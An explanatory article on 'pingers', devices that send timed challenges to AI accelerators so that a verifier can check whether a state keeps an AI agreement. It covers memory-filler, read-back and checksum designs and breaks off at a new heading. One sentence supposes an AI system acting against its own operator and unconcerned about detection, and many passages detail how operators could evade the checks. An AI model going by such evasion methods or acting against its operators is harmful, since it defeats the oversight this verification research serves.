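# Pinger devices that challenge AI accelerators to verify how they are used

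## What a pinger is and what it is asked to prove

A pinger is a small device that sits close to an AI accelerator, the specialised hardware on which companies train and run AI models. It sends the accelerator unpredictable questions and times the answers. The accelerator can answer each question in time only if a stated condition holds, for instance that its memory contains certain data or has no room left for anything else. A correct answer before the deadline is evidence that the condition holds, and it does not depend on the accelerator's reports about itself, which its owner could falsify.

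Pingers are one of several proposed tools for checking whether states keep agreements on AI. The most direct description is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper treats the pinger as an optional part of a larger system. Nobody has yet shown a pinger working in an AI data centre.

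### The agreement and its parties

These agreements would permit some AI workloads and forbid others. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, points out that a total ban would be easier to check, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and cooling when it is running. The note gives two reasons one might still want a partial ban: people may be attached to their AI assistants, and a pause in development might need less political will if existing models could keep running. In its example, the owner of the chips is allowed to use them for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The worry is that the owner is secretly using the same chips to train a more powerful model. *Article VII*, a draft treaty article on chip use on the website If Anyone Builds It, also separates permitted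 inference from prohibited training. It would require owners to power off any hardware for which the available checks give too little assurance, so how much AI the parties could keep using would depend on how good the checks are.

Cankaya's sample rules are more ambitious. Developers would report their models during and after training, deploy only models on an agreed whitelist, and prevent blacklisted uses such as covert influence campaigns. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of a permitted model for forbidden work. A pinger does little to detect this directly, since the memory holds the same model either way.

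The operator, called the prover in the technical literature, owns and runs the accelerators. The verifier wants evidence of how the operator uses them. Under a treaty between two states, each would verify how the other uses its accelerators. *if you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language retelling of Cankaya's proposal, compares this with nuclear arms control, under which American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. It adds that rival AI companies, or a government agency and a company, could use the same arrangement.

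Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. The operator may be a government working with all its domestic companies, and the verifier may be a similar coalition that hopes to steal the operator's models and data. The first assumption rules out some simple checks. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the number of accelerators in use as a weak sign of a large training run in an international setting, because the whole country is in effect one customer and can split a large job into many small ones that look innocuous.

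A pinger can only challenge hardware that the verifier knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go to such facilities, and finding hidden chips. Pingers address the first problem. They expect finding hidden chips to become intractable soonest as violations require less computing, and better pingers would not change that.

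### An adversary that cheats only in secret

Perfect security against a hostile state inside its own data centre is probably out of reach. Cankaya argues that the verifier does not need it, and borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Their covert adversary is a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party has no reason to cheat when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. Suppose a hidden training run is worth 10 units to the operator and exposure would cost it 100. Any chance of detection above one in ten is then enough.

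This makes random sampling attractive. If a fraction *f* of the items open to inspection is bad and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, it finds at least one bad item with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, regardless of the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's table, 100 checks expose a one per cent flaw rate with a probability of 63%, and 300 checks with a probability of 95%. For a pinger, the items are memory locations. If an operator had deleted one per cent of the data it promised to keep, 300 questions about single random locations would therefore have a 95% chance of exposing it, provided that a question about missing data always produces a wrong or late answer. Most of the difficulty in designing a pinger is in meeting that condition.

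Deterrence also depends on the verifier being able to tell what caused an alarm. A failed check might come from an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or faulty software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and leaves much of it open. A commenter on the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argued that a cheater could stay within the normal range of errors and rely on the verifier getting used to false alarms and dismissing anomalies. This objection is fairly serious for pingers because response times vary even when nothing has changed. An operator could try to hide a small delay within this variation, which engineers call jitter.

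Another commenter noted that the model covers only human coalitions. An AI system acting against its own operator might not care about being caught later, so satisfying the inequality would not deter it. Cankaya concedes that an operator can secretly test attacks on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only those that worked.

### Where a server keeps its data

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines an accelerator as a circuit board that carries an AI chip, memory and other components. A server is an enclosure that holds several accelerators and their supporting chips, and a cluster consists of racks of connected servers.

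The accelerator's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. It normally holds the weights of any model in use, which are the numbers produced by training. The server also has an ordinary processor, the CPU, with its own memory (DRAM), here called host memory. Disks, usually solid-state drives, hold far more than either memory and keep their contents without power, but they respond much more slowly. The accelerator and CPU chips also contain small stores called registers and caches.

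The PCIe bus, the standard connection inside a server, joins the CPU to the accelerators, disks and network card. The network card connects the server to other machines. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one machine can read another's memory over the network with little delay. Accelerators also have faster links to each other, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which let one accelerator access its neighbours' HBM.

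Each of these connections gives a dishonest operator another place to store data. The operator might promise to keep certain data in one accelerator's HBM, but store it in host memory or on another server and fetch it whenever a challenge arrives. The fetch takes from a fraction of a microsecond to many microseconds, depending on the route, and this delay is almost the only evidence available to an outside device. Cankaya therefore groups memory into response-time domains. A domain is a set of memory locations that the pinger, from its position, cannot distinguish by response time. The boundary of a domain may not match that of a server. For example, a pinger that can detect only large timing differences might distinguish memory from disk but confuse the memory of two neighbouring machines.

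### One ping, from nonce to verdict

Suppose the operator has declared that a particular accelerator's HBM holds a particular block of data. A single ping could then run as follows.

1. The pinger draws a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. If the operator could predict the nonce, it could prepare the answer in advance.
2. The pinger sends the challenge and starts its clock. The nonce determines which places in memory the accelerator has to read, and it also enters the calculation, so an old answer is of no use.
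3. The accelerator reads those places, computes a short result from their contents and returns it.
4. The pinger stops its clock and compares the time with the deadline, the longest response time that the parties accept as honest.
5. The verifier checks the result. If the data is filler, meaning random-looking data that the verifier supplied or can regenerate, it can do this alone. Model weights are confidential, so there the check needs a detour. The verifier keeps a commitment, a cryptographic hash that fixes the data without revealing it, and the operator later produces the data for a random sample of pings inside a sealed auditing room in its own facility.
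6. A correct and punctual answer passes, and a wrong one calls for an investigation. A late one is harder to judge, because jitter delays some honest answers too, so the verdict has to rest on the pattern over many pings.

Cankaya lists four ways to evade such a test. The operator can store the data elsewhere, recompute it when asked, have another machine do the calculation, or disable the checker. The deadline is meant to defeat the first three, which should all take extra time. Only guards, cameras and inspections help against the fourth.

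### The claims

The working paper tests two claims about memory, that certain data is present, such as the weights of a permitted model, and that no memory is free. Cankaya presents the second as a special case of the first, because if the verifier knows how much data a device can hold, and pings confirm that it holds that much incompressible filler, the device can't hold anything else.

The second claim is the stronger one for an agreement that forbids training, because showing that a permitted model is present doesn't rule out a second model elsewhere in memory. A full memory leaves no room for one. Training also needs space for a model's weights, the corrections to them and intermediate results, so an operator without that space cannot easily proceed. The LessWrong note tries to make this precise by arguing that an operator whose memory is full can run, roughly, only computations that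 fit in the little space left. Its author warns that the note probably contains major errors, so the argument is best taken as a sketch.

Another claim is about whether the accelerator's computing capacity, meaning its ability to do arithmetic, is free or occupied. Memory use does not show which, because the processor may be idle while memory is full of filler, or busy while using little memory. To test for free capacity, the pinger sends a surprise task that would occupy the whole chip for a known time. An answer on time shows that the chip was available, or at least that the operator could drop whatever else was running. To show that capacity is occupied, the pinger sends such tasks back to back, leaving no time for other work.

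*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests how strict such a test might have to be. One of the more aggressive measures it considers is a proof of work or proof of memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation. Developers could then use at most 5% of their computing to secretly generate the practice attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. The essay estimates that such measures, taken early enough, could probably delay AI training by at least a year.

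### Taps, on-chip logic and location checks

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable for recording or checking. In Cankaya's system, taps are the default source of evidence. They hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, which can later demand the underlying data for a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device of this type for all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. Later checks of correctness and compliance can use the device's output as raw evidence.

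A tap observes data in motion, while a pinger checks data at rest. Software that runs inside a server and sends nothing over the tapped cable leaves no record at the tap, but it still takes up memory. A pinger does not reveal what users asked a model to do, however. Cankaya prefers taps as the default because a memory probe has to sit much closer to its target, which makes it more complex and expensive to install. He suggests that a tap with precise timestamps could double as a pinger if the verifier only needs to distinguish memory domains coarsely, whereas a finer distinction might require a probe for every server. The forum version adds that tests that fill and query an entire device can work from further away than tests that distinguish one small region of memory from a slightly slower neighbour.

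Many other proposals would put the monitoring inside the accelerator. Some would use trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can sign statements about the software they run. Others would add small chips beneath the HBM to monitor memory traffic. Such logic could collect far more information than a pinger, but both states have to trust it. Cankaya cites research in which changing a chip's chemical doping created a back door without adding any circuitry, and he concludes that rivals should stop looking for a processor they can both trust. The verifier has to trust a pinger but can build it in its own country, though the operator still has to be sure that it leaks nothing.

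The approaches also differ in how soon they could be used. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that changing the chip itself takes more than two years, so verification logic designed now could reach Nvidia's products in 2028 at the earliest. Adding a small controller to the circuit board might take a few months. An outside device could in principle work with accelerators that are already installed, including those without any security features. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether outside methods can cover every such case. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that they compare, four include both off-chip verification and on-chip mechanisms, and the other four include neither. The off-chip measures they describe are measurements of power and network activity, which do not involve sending the chip a challenge.

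Location checks, like pingers, time an answer. A server at a known place sends a challenge over the internet, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. This may show that a chip has not left a country, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing there. The check also depends on a key inside the chip, whereas a pinger relies on how quickly the hardware can reach its own memory.

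### The name and the state of the work

Ping, named after sonar, is a common network tool that sends a short message to another machine and measures how long the reply takes. Cankaya's paper appears to be the first to apply the word to AI accelerators, writing of "memory pinging" and "memory pingers", though someone may have used these terms informally before. The paper also uses "memory challenges" and "memory probes". The idea is older than the name, and Cankaya cites earlier work on "memory-printing" for phones and other small devices, in which a verifier fills a device's free memory and uses response times to detect software that has moved to slower storage.

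The evidence for AI servers is thin. Cankaya writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has demonstrated a timing probe on a network that can tell one server's memory from another's. The closest hardware work is from the engineering firm Amodo Design. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports the firm's first experiments with wiping the memory of Nvidia H200 accelerators and proving that the wipe took place. The post estimates that a full wipe of a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write, or 43 minutes if the disks are ignored. These estimates cover only the time to fill memory in preparation for a ping. Cankaya still lists as future work the basic measurements of how fast each kind of memory responds to a probe at the server's network port, at a PCIe slot inside the server, or a few network switches away.

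## Writing a challenge about memory

A challenge about memory has to be easy for an accelerator that holds the right data, and slow or impossible for one that doesn't. There are three main kinds. The pinger can ask for randomly chosen blocks of data that the operator has declared. It can have the operator fill the memory with meaningless data and then ask for random pieces of that. Or it can ask for a digest, a short value that depends on everything in memory. The first two kinds take little effort to answer but can miss a small deletion. A digest reveals almost any change, but the accelerator has to read its whole memory to compute it.

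### Reading back declared data

Suppose an operator declares that an accelerator holds the weights of a permitted model. Before the first challenge, the operator divides the weights into numbered blocks of, say, 4 kilobytes and commits to them. A Merkle tree is a convenient way to do this. The operator hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and gives that hash to the verifier. To prove later that a block was part of the data, the operator shows the block and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 100 GB of weights, there are about 24 million blocks, and 25 neighbouring hashes are enough to prove that a block belongs.

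Each ping then carries a random block number and a nonce, and the accelerator hashes that block together with the nonce and returns the result. In the later audit, equipment in the sealed room checks a sample of the blocks against the commitment and recalculates the hashes.

Without the nonce, the operator could hash every block once, delete the blocks and keep only the hashes. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so this would free more than 99% of the space. The answer should also depend on the whole block, because if the pinger asked for single bytes, an operator that had deleted 1% of each block would fail only one question in a hundred. With whole-block answers, that operator fails every time, so a cheater does better to delete a few blocks completely.

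Software on the accelerator could read HBM, or an outside device could read it directly through the PCIe bus. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on adding trusted monitoring processors to AI hardware, suggests using such direct reads to recompute a sample of an accelerator's results. It lists as an open question whether there are ways to increase confidence in these reads. They are open to doubt because the accelerator's own circuits handle the request and might supply data from somewhere else.

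Read-back has two other weaknesses. The verifier did not choose the data, so the operator may find regularities in the weights and use them to store the weights in less space. The operator might also keep the weights elsewhere and load them shortly before it expects a challenge. Cankaya argues that a challenge prevents this if it is unpredictable and covers the memory's full capacity, because the operator then has no spare memory to prepare in.

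### Filling the memory

The verifier has the operator load filler data into all of the memory to show that none of it is free. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a version that needs very little communication, as part of a scheme for regularly erasing anything an operator might be hiding.

1. The verifier sends a seed, which is a short random number.
2. The accelerator expands the seed into enough pseudorandom data to fill its memory. The calculation is deliberately laborious.
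3. The pinger asks randomly chosen accelerators for randomly chosen pieces of this data.
4. The verifier calculates the same pieces from the seed and compares them with the answers.
5. The operator reloads the permitted model over a fast connection and resumes work.

The filler has to be incompressible. If 100 GB of filler could shrink to 10 GB, an operator could store the compressed version and pass every challenge with 90 GB free. Using random data as filler prevents this almost completely. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so any given compression method can shorten fewer than one in 2^99 random strings by 100 bits or more.

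Ordinary compression programs cannot shrink pseudorandom filler, but a seed of only a few bytes is enough to reproduce all of it. An operator could delete the filler, keep the seed and recalculate each piece when a question arrives. The filler must therefore be designed so that regenerating any piece that might be needed to answer a question takes longer than the deadline allows.

Suppose, for example, that an accelerator has 10,000 cores, each of which computes one hash in a microsecond, and that every 32-byte piece of filler is a single hash of the seed and the piece's number. The operator could regenerate any piece in a microsecond, probably too fast for an outside device to notice. Now suppose that each piece is instead the result of 1,000 hashes in a row, each taking the previous one as input. Regenerating a piece then takes a millisecond, and extra cores don't help because the steps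 have to happen in order. Filling 100 GB requires about three trillion hashes, which takes all the accelerator's cores about five minutes. The verifier's work remains small because it recalculates only the pieces it asked for.

Each piece of filler must itself take a lot of computation to produce. Storing every hash in one long chain, with each hash serving as both a piece of filler and the input to the next, would save effort, but the operator could then keep only every tenth hash and recompute any of the nine between on request in at most nine steps. This would free 90% of the memory.

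Ordinary hashing may also be a poor choice because specialised chips can do it very quickly. Memory-hard functions, which run slowly on machines with little memory, might work better. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adapts such functions to GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator. However, it examines whether the functions leave measurable signs of how busy the chip is, and explicitly does not aim to design a protocol.

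Each accelerator also needs its own seed. If a hundred accelerators were supposed to hold the same filler, one could keep the only copy and send it to the others.

The verifier can prevent regeneration by sending the filler itself and keeping the seed secret. The pinger doesn't have to store a copy, because it can recreate any piece from the seed when it needs to check an answer. The drawback is the amount of data. Sending enough to fill an accelerator with 100 GB of memory would take about 17 minutes at 0.1 GB per second. The memory-printing work for phones took a similar approach. According to Cankaya, it used a secret key to generate the filler and wrote it to memory in scattered order.

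Cankaya's working paper of 23 June 2026 also lists "Computational accounting", which he expected to be published soon. In his summary, an outside auditor on the network sends a stream of bytes that fills all of a machine's DRAM, HBM and caches, then asks for the bytes at random positions under a deadline. This would be the closest match to the filler challenge described here. Searches in early October 2026 did not find the work, so it is unclear how the protocol works in detail or whether anyone has tested it on real accelerators.

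### How many samples are enough

The formula for random sampling follows from the odds of a single question. If a fraction *f* of the filler is missing, one question hits a surviving piece with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent questions all do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The pinger therefore exposes the deletion with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Solving for *k* gives the number of questions needed to reach a detection probability *p*:

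*k* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*).

If a small fraction *f* of the data is missing, the pinger needs about 4.6/*f* questions to detect this with 99% probability. For example, it needs 459 questions if 1% of the data is missing.

The slow-training essay sets a much stricter target, which is to exclude a hidden model of 1 GB in a group of 100 accelerators with 192 GB each. The hidden model would take up about 0.005% of the group's 19,200 GB of memory. The essay leaves open how many questions this would take, but by the formula it is about 88,400.

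| Missing share of memory | Questions for 95% detection | Questions for 99% detection | Questions for 99% detection if each answer is one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,209 |
| 1 GB in 19,200 GB | about 57,500 | about 88,400 | about 176,800 |

Even the largest of these numbers, 88,400 questions, looks manageable. Spread over 100 accelerators, it comes to 884 questions each. If each question took ten microseconds, a single pinger could get through all 88,400 one after another in less than a second.

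The formula has no term for the size of the data centre because it assumes the verifier cares about a fixed share of the memory. But a hidden model has a fixed size, so its share shrinks as the group of accelerators grows. With 1,000 accelerators instead of 100, the pinger would need about 884,000 questions to find the same gigabyte, which is still 884 per accelerator.

Smaller hidden objects are a more serious problem. The essay finds no strong argument that developers couldn't divide a model into many small "experts" of 10 megabytes each. Finding one of these in the same group would take nearly nine million questions. An operator would presumably need many such experts to gain much, and each additional one makes detection easier. Still, the verifier has to decide the smallest hidden object it cares about before it can choose a sample size.

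The last column of the table deals with guessing. The formula assumes that the operator always fails when a question hits missing data. If the answer is only one bit long, the operator can guess and will be right half the time, so each question is worth half as much and the pinger has to ask about twice as many. In general, if an operator without the data passes a question with probability *g*, the detection probability falls to

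1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *g*))^*k*.

A 64-bit answer leaves practically no chance of guessing correctly. But the correction for guessing also applies to an operator that sometimes fetches the missing data in time from elsewhere, and longer answers don't prevent this.

### A digest of the whole memory

For a digest, the pinger sends a nonce, and the accelerator combines it with everything in its memory and returns a short result. Because the digest covers all the data, the pinger doesn't have to pick the missing part by chance. If the design is good, an operator that lacks even a small part of the data can only guess the result.

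The nonce has to affect the calculation from the beginning. Suppose the correct response were a hash of the memory's contents followed by the nonce. SHA-256 processes its input in order and keeps only a small internal state. The operator could run it over the memory once, save this state and delete the contents. When a nonce arrived, the operator could resume from the saved state and answer correctly at once. Putting the nonce first prevents this, but the accelerator then has to process its memory in order, which makes poor use of a chip that gets its speed from doing thousands of operations in parallel. A better method is to multiply each piece of memory by its own random number, derived from the nonce, and add up the products.

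Two earlier projects that Cankaya cites use calculations of this general type. SAGE runs a checksum that occupies all of a GPU's processing units and registers, so data can't be hidden there and has to be stored in HBM. MULTIPASS is designed to detect data that doesn't fit in a chip's own small memory. It has the chip evaluate a randomised polynomial, which has a proven trade-off between space and time. Any extra data the operator wants to keep then has to move off the chip, where access is slower.

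### The memory exhaustion protocol

The LessWrong research note on software-based verification gives a more explicit challenge design for AI accelerators. Its author developed the ideas with Nathan Sheffield, who has not reviewed the note for errors. The author credits Luke Marks and Daniel Reuter with the idea of exhausting an operator's memory and calls an exchange that does this a memory exhaustion protocol.

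The main protocol covers the simplest possible agreement, under which the machine does nothing. In a version without a clock, the verifier fills 99% of the memory with random bits, waits, then asks for all of them back. This requires sending almost the entire contents of the memory twice, whereas the timed version requires only short messages.

1. The verifier sends a random seed of 100 bits.
2. The machine feeds the seed into a slow function and stores the output, *M*, which fills 99% of its memory.
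3. The verifier sends a fresh 100-bit seed. The machine expands it into a pseudorandom string *r* as long as *M*, by hashing the seed together with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. The machine calculates the dot product of *r* and *M*. It multiplies each bit of *r* by the matching bit of *M*, adds up the results, and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.
5. The verifier reports the operator if the bit is wrong, or if it took more than twice as long as an honest machine needs. It can check the bit later, at its leisure.
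6. The next fresh seed follows as soon as the connection allows, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the end of the agreed period.

The slow function applies SHA-256 many times for each block of its output. The challenge's author makes it slow enough that recalculating even a small fraction ε of the memory takes more than ten times as long as an honest answer. An operator that has deleted this much and tries to recalculate it misses the deadline by a wide margin. The questions follow one another without a break, so the machine also has no time for anything else.

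The security claim quantifies the idea that an operator with a full memory can run only what fits in the space left. The protocol should detect any computation that needs more than a chosen fraction ε of the memory with at least 99% probability. It should never flag an honest operator, and it should at most double the time and memory that the permitted computation needs, apart from a fixed start-up overhead.

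A program can still compute in a full memory by borrowing the space that the filler occupies, as long as it restores the filler before anyone asks about it. Computer scientists call this catalytic space because the filler, like a chemical catalyst, ends up unchanged. The note's definition of what an operator can still do includes such programs, though its author thinks the borrowed space probably isn't much use. The clockless version relies on an unproven but widely held type of assumption about the limits of computation, under which random filler is no more helpful than any other contents would be.

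The one-bit answer is easy to guess. An operator that has deleted part of *M* can still calculate the part of the sum that comes from the bits it kept. The missing bits look random to the operator, so their part of the sum is equally likely to be even or odd, and the operator answers correctly half the time. One round therefore exposes the operator with a probability of one half, and seven rounds do so with a probability of more than 99%. After twenty rounds, the operator's chance of escaping is about one in a million. These odds hardly depend on how much data is missing, so seven rounds on each accelerator would find the hidden gigabyte for which random sampling needs 884 questions per accelerator. But seven rounds require reading 1.3 terabytes from an accelerator with 192 GB of memory, while 884 blocks of 4 kilobytes total less than 4 megabytes.

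This sensitivity makes accidental faults harder to distinguish from cheating. If a single bit of *M* flips, the answer changes whenever the matching bit of *r* is 1, which is half the time. An honest machine with one faulty bit would produce the same pattern of errors as a cheater who guesses. To tell them apart, the verifier could ask for digests of each half of the memory, then of the halves of whichever half fails, and so on. After about 40 steps, it would find either a single bad bit or a large region with errors throughout.

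The author also assumes, for simplicity, that an honest answer takes exactly as long as sending the next seed, but concedes that there is no reason it should. On real hardware, the two times can be far apart. By the note's rounded figures for an H100, an Nvidia accelerator, sending 100 bits takes about an eighth of a microsecond, while reading 100 GB of memory once takes about 30 milliseconds, roughly 250,000 times as long. Expanding the seed also takes about three billion hashes. The author bases the slow function's running time on the connection speed, but a practical version would have to base it on the actual answering time.

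The 1% of memory that the filler leaves free is also a problem. An honest machine needs some free memory to calculate its answers, but across 100 accelerators with 192 GB each, 1% adds up to 192 GB, far more than the hidden 1 GB model that the slow-training essay proposes to exclude. The protocol could use more filler, but someone would have to find out how little working memory an accelerator needs.

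The note is unpolished and preliminary. Its author calls the protocol "very brittle in several ways" and leaves open whether it works on an H100. The author also thinks the security definition should account for time. It might be more accurate to claim that an operator has little free space most of the time, or that it must periodically erase most of its stored data. That would be a weaker guarantee than an empty machine, but it could still be enough to disrupt a training run, which has to preserve its progress from one step to the next.

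### Keeping the CPU out of the calculation

The simple model behind the protocol has one processor and one memory, but a real server also has disks and a CPU that a dishonest operator could use. The operator could keep some of the filler on disk and fetch it when needed, though the author thinks a good design can prevent this because disks are so much slower than HBM. The operator could also have the CPU do some of the work, and the author calls the defence against this "fairly dicey".

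However, a dot product is easy to split up. The operator can move part of *M* to host memory, have the CPU calculate the sum for that part, and combine it with the accelerator's own result. The CPU has to send back only one bit, so this works even if the connection between the two is slow.

By the note's figures, an H100's general-purpose cores are about 30 times as fast as a ten-core CPU. If arithmetic limits the speed, the CPU could process about 3% of the data in the time an honest machine needs for all of it, and about 6% within the protocol's limit of twice that time. The operator could then use the freed accelerator memory for something else.

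The author proposes replacing the dot product with a matrix multiplication, for which accelerators have special circuits called tensor cores. By the same figures, these are about 3,000 times as fast as the CPU, and the share of the memory that the CPU could cover within the limit drops to about 0.06%, or around 60 megabytes on an accelerator with 100 GB. Server CPUs often have many more than ten cores, so the real figure could be several times higher. Multiplying the memory by a matrix of random numbers amounts to calculating many dot products at once, so the answer would also be too long to guess. The author does not specify the details of such a scheme. It would not help against a neighbouring accelerator with its own tensor cores, in which case the challenge would rely entirely on the deadline.

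A good memory challenge for an accelerator should consist of work that accelerators do unusually well, which means a great deal of parallel arithmetic on data that only HBM can deliver fast enough. Making every step depend on the result of the previous one would also stop the operator from splitting the work, but it would probably let a CPU answer in the accelerator's place. *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) presents a function built from such sequential memory operations, intended for purposes such as proving who wrote a text. In tests on 17 CPU platforms and four types of GPU, the GPUs were 14 to 19 times slower than a consumer CPU. If a pinger used a function like this, the operator could keep the data in host memory and have the CPU answer well before the deadline.

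### Leaving room for permitted work

An agreement that allows inference needs more than a test for idle machines. The obvious approach combines read-back with filler. The permitted model takes up part of the memory, filler takes up the rest, and the pinger checks both. This leaves out the temporary data that a model produces as it answers requests, which changes constantly in ways the verifier can't predict. Cankaya lists an unsolved problem: designing a protocol that covers enough types of data for the operator to work more or less normally.

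The LessWrong note describes a more radical idea, in which the verifier would scramble the memory's contents with a secret method and give the operator a program that unscrambles a small part, performs one step of the permitted computation and scrambles it again. The program would have to be obfuscated so that the operator could run it without being able to work out how it unscrambles the data. The memory would then be useless for anything except the permitted computation. The scheme's security is only a conjecture, and the cryptographic tools it depends on would slow the computation down enormously. Tailoring the scheme to a few operations that neural networks use, such as matrix multiplication, might make it more practical.

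The author doubts that software is the right way to check inference. If the United States and China wanted to let each other run one fixed model, they could put the accelerators in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up every machine together. This objection is strong where the parties are willing to share a site and give up control of their hardware, but weaker for the many accelerators already in the operator's own data centres, which are the ones a pinger is meant for.

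## Writing a challenge about computing capacity

To find out whether an accelerator's processors are free, the pinger sets a calculation that needs the whole chip and times the answer. Suppose the calculation takes half a second on an idle accelerator. If other work occupies a tenth of the chip, only nine tenths remain for the calculation, which then takes about 0.56 seconds. In general, other work that occupies a share *b* of the capacity stretches the running time from *T* to

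*T* / (1 − *b*).

This works only if the calculation leaves no part of the chip idle, because other work could run in the idle part without delaying the answer. There must also be no quicker way to reach the answer, or the operator could use the time saved for other work. The running time must be steady enough for a small delay to stand out. Two research groups have tried to meet these conditions on Nvidia GPUs, although neither set out to build a pinger.

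### A checksum that fills the chip

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for protecting people who run sensitive programs on a GPU in a server that an attacker may control. Before sending a program, the user needs evidence that the attacker's software isn't running on the GPU. An enclave, a protected area of the server's Intel CPU, acts as the pinger. It sends the challenge, times the answer and checks it.

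The challenge is a program that computes a checksum of its own code. Altering the program changes the checksum unless the attacker adds instructions to hide the change, and those instructions take extra time to run. On an Nvidia A100, the test runs roughly as follows.

1. The enclave sends a random number to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, the units into which its cores are grouped.
2. Each multiprocessor starts 2,048 threads with 32 registers each, which uses all 65,536 of its registers. If an attacker's code needs registers too, some values have to move to shared memory, where access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4.
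3. Each thread reads a piece of the program's code and adds it to the checksum. The location depends on the checksum so far, so an attacker who has changed any of the code has to intercept every read.
4. A read takes 250 to 500 cycles. The thread spends this time on a long series of shifts and additions, alternating between two kinds of arithmetic unit to keep both busy.
5. After 100,000 rounds, the GPU adds up the checksums of all threads and returns one number.

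Ordinary compiled code was too slow for the challenge because an attacker could have written a faster version and used the time gained. Nvidia publishes little about its GPUs' machine instructions, so the researchers had to work out the format themselves. Their optimised code ran about 230% faster than the compiled version.

### How small a delay SAGE could detect

Over 100 runs, the checksum took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds, and used 99% of the GPU's peak instruction rate. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 milliseconds, and estimated that an honest GPU would exceed it about once in 200 runs. They then lengthened the 428-instruction loop by one instruction that does nothing. The average rose to 497.7 milliseconds, and the fastest run took 496.6, which was above the limit. They concluded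 that an attacker could not add even one instruction unnoticed.

The gap between the limit and the fastest altered run is only 0.2 milliseconds, so this conclusion has little room for error. The limit is more useful for a pinger because, by the formula above, other work could occupy only about 0.5% of the chip before the average run exceeded the limit.

However, this version lacks one of SAGE's defences. The full program also rewrites one of its own instructions in every round, so that an attacker can't run an altered copy while computing the checksum of the intact original. The A100 has no command to reload a changed instruction, so the researchers had to make the loop long enough, at 8,342 instructions, to overflow the instruction cache. The GPU then spent much of its time waiting and reached only 75% of its peak rate, which leaves room for hidden work. Adding an inner loop brought it back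 to 100%, but a run then took 12.4 seconds, and checking the answer took between 8 and 39 minutes. Ivanov and colleagues considered this impractical, so the one-instruction result does not carry over to the complete design.

Even the simpler version is slow to check, because the enclave has to repeat the whole calculation on a CPU. This took 21.6 seconds on a server with two AMD processors and 102 seconds on the Intel machine, or 44 and 206 times as long as on the GPU. A small pinger would probably be slower still. The verifier could instead calculate answers in advance on its own A100 and load the pinger with a secret list of random numbers and their answers. The pinger would use each number only once.

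Excluding the checksum, SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of user programs that took more than 14.24 milliseconds. Copying input data into protected memory took about 2.2 milliseconds per gigabyte.

SAGE also assumes a weaker opponent than a pinger would face. It assumes that the user knows exactly which hardware is in the server and that the attacker can change only the software. The 2022 preprint of *SAGE* had allowed for an attacker with physical access to the server, though not one who attacks the GPU chip itself. An operator under a treaty owns the hardware and could replace it, change its clock speed, or forward the challenge to another GPU. To prevent forwarding within a server, SAGE tests the most powerful GPU first and keeps it under control while testing the others. To prevent forwarding to other servers, it uses a checksum short enough that the permitted variation in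 response time is smaller than the network delay. In the A100 test, the limit was 2.3 milliseconds above the average, so the few microseconds needed to forward the challenge over RDMA would have gone unnoticed.

### What has followed SAGE

Nvidia has since built attestation, a signed statement about what a chip is running, into its hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the GPU combines a secret fused into the chip with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key. A user can then check the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia. On a server with an H200 GPU, *EnclaveX* (2026) also checks the individual application, which takes about 1% more time than the built-in attestation alone.

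For most cloud customers, this is easier than timing a checksum. But rival states would have to trust Nvidia's keys and chips. Attestation also identifies the GPU's firmware and driver, but doesn't show how much of its capacity is in use. Ivanov and colleagues see software checks as a backup in case the hardware turns out to be flawed.

Research on checking GPUs from outside has continued. *WarpGuard* (2026), which cites SAGE, aims to verify the order in which a program's steps run across the CPU and GPU. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) condenses response times from a remote GPU into a small certificate that a verifier can check without owning a GPU. The certificate's hashes would reveal later changes to the data, but they can't show that the operator reported the times honestly. A pinger avoids this problem because its clock is outside the operator's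 hardware.

### Parallel puzzles

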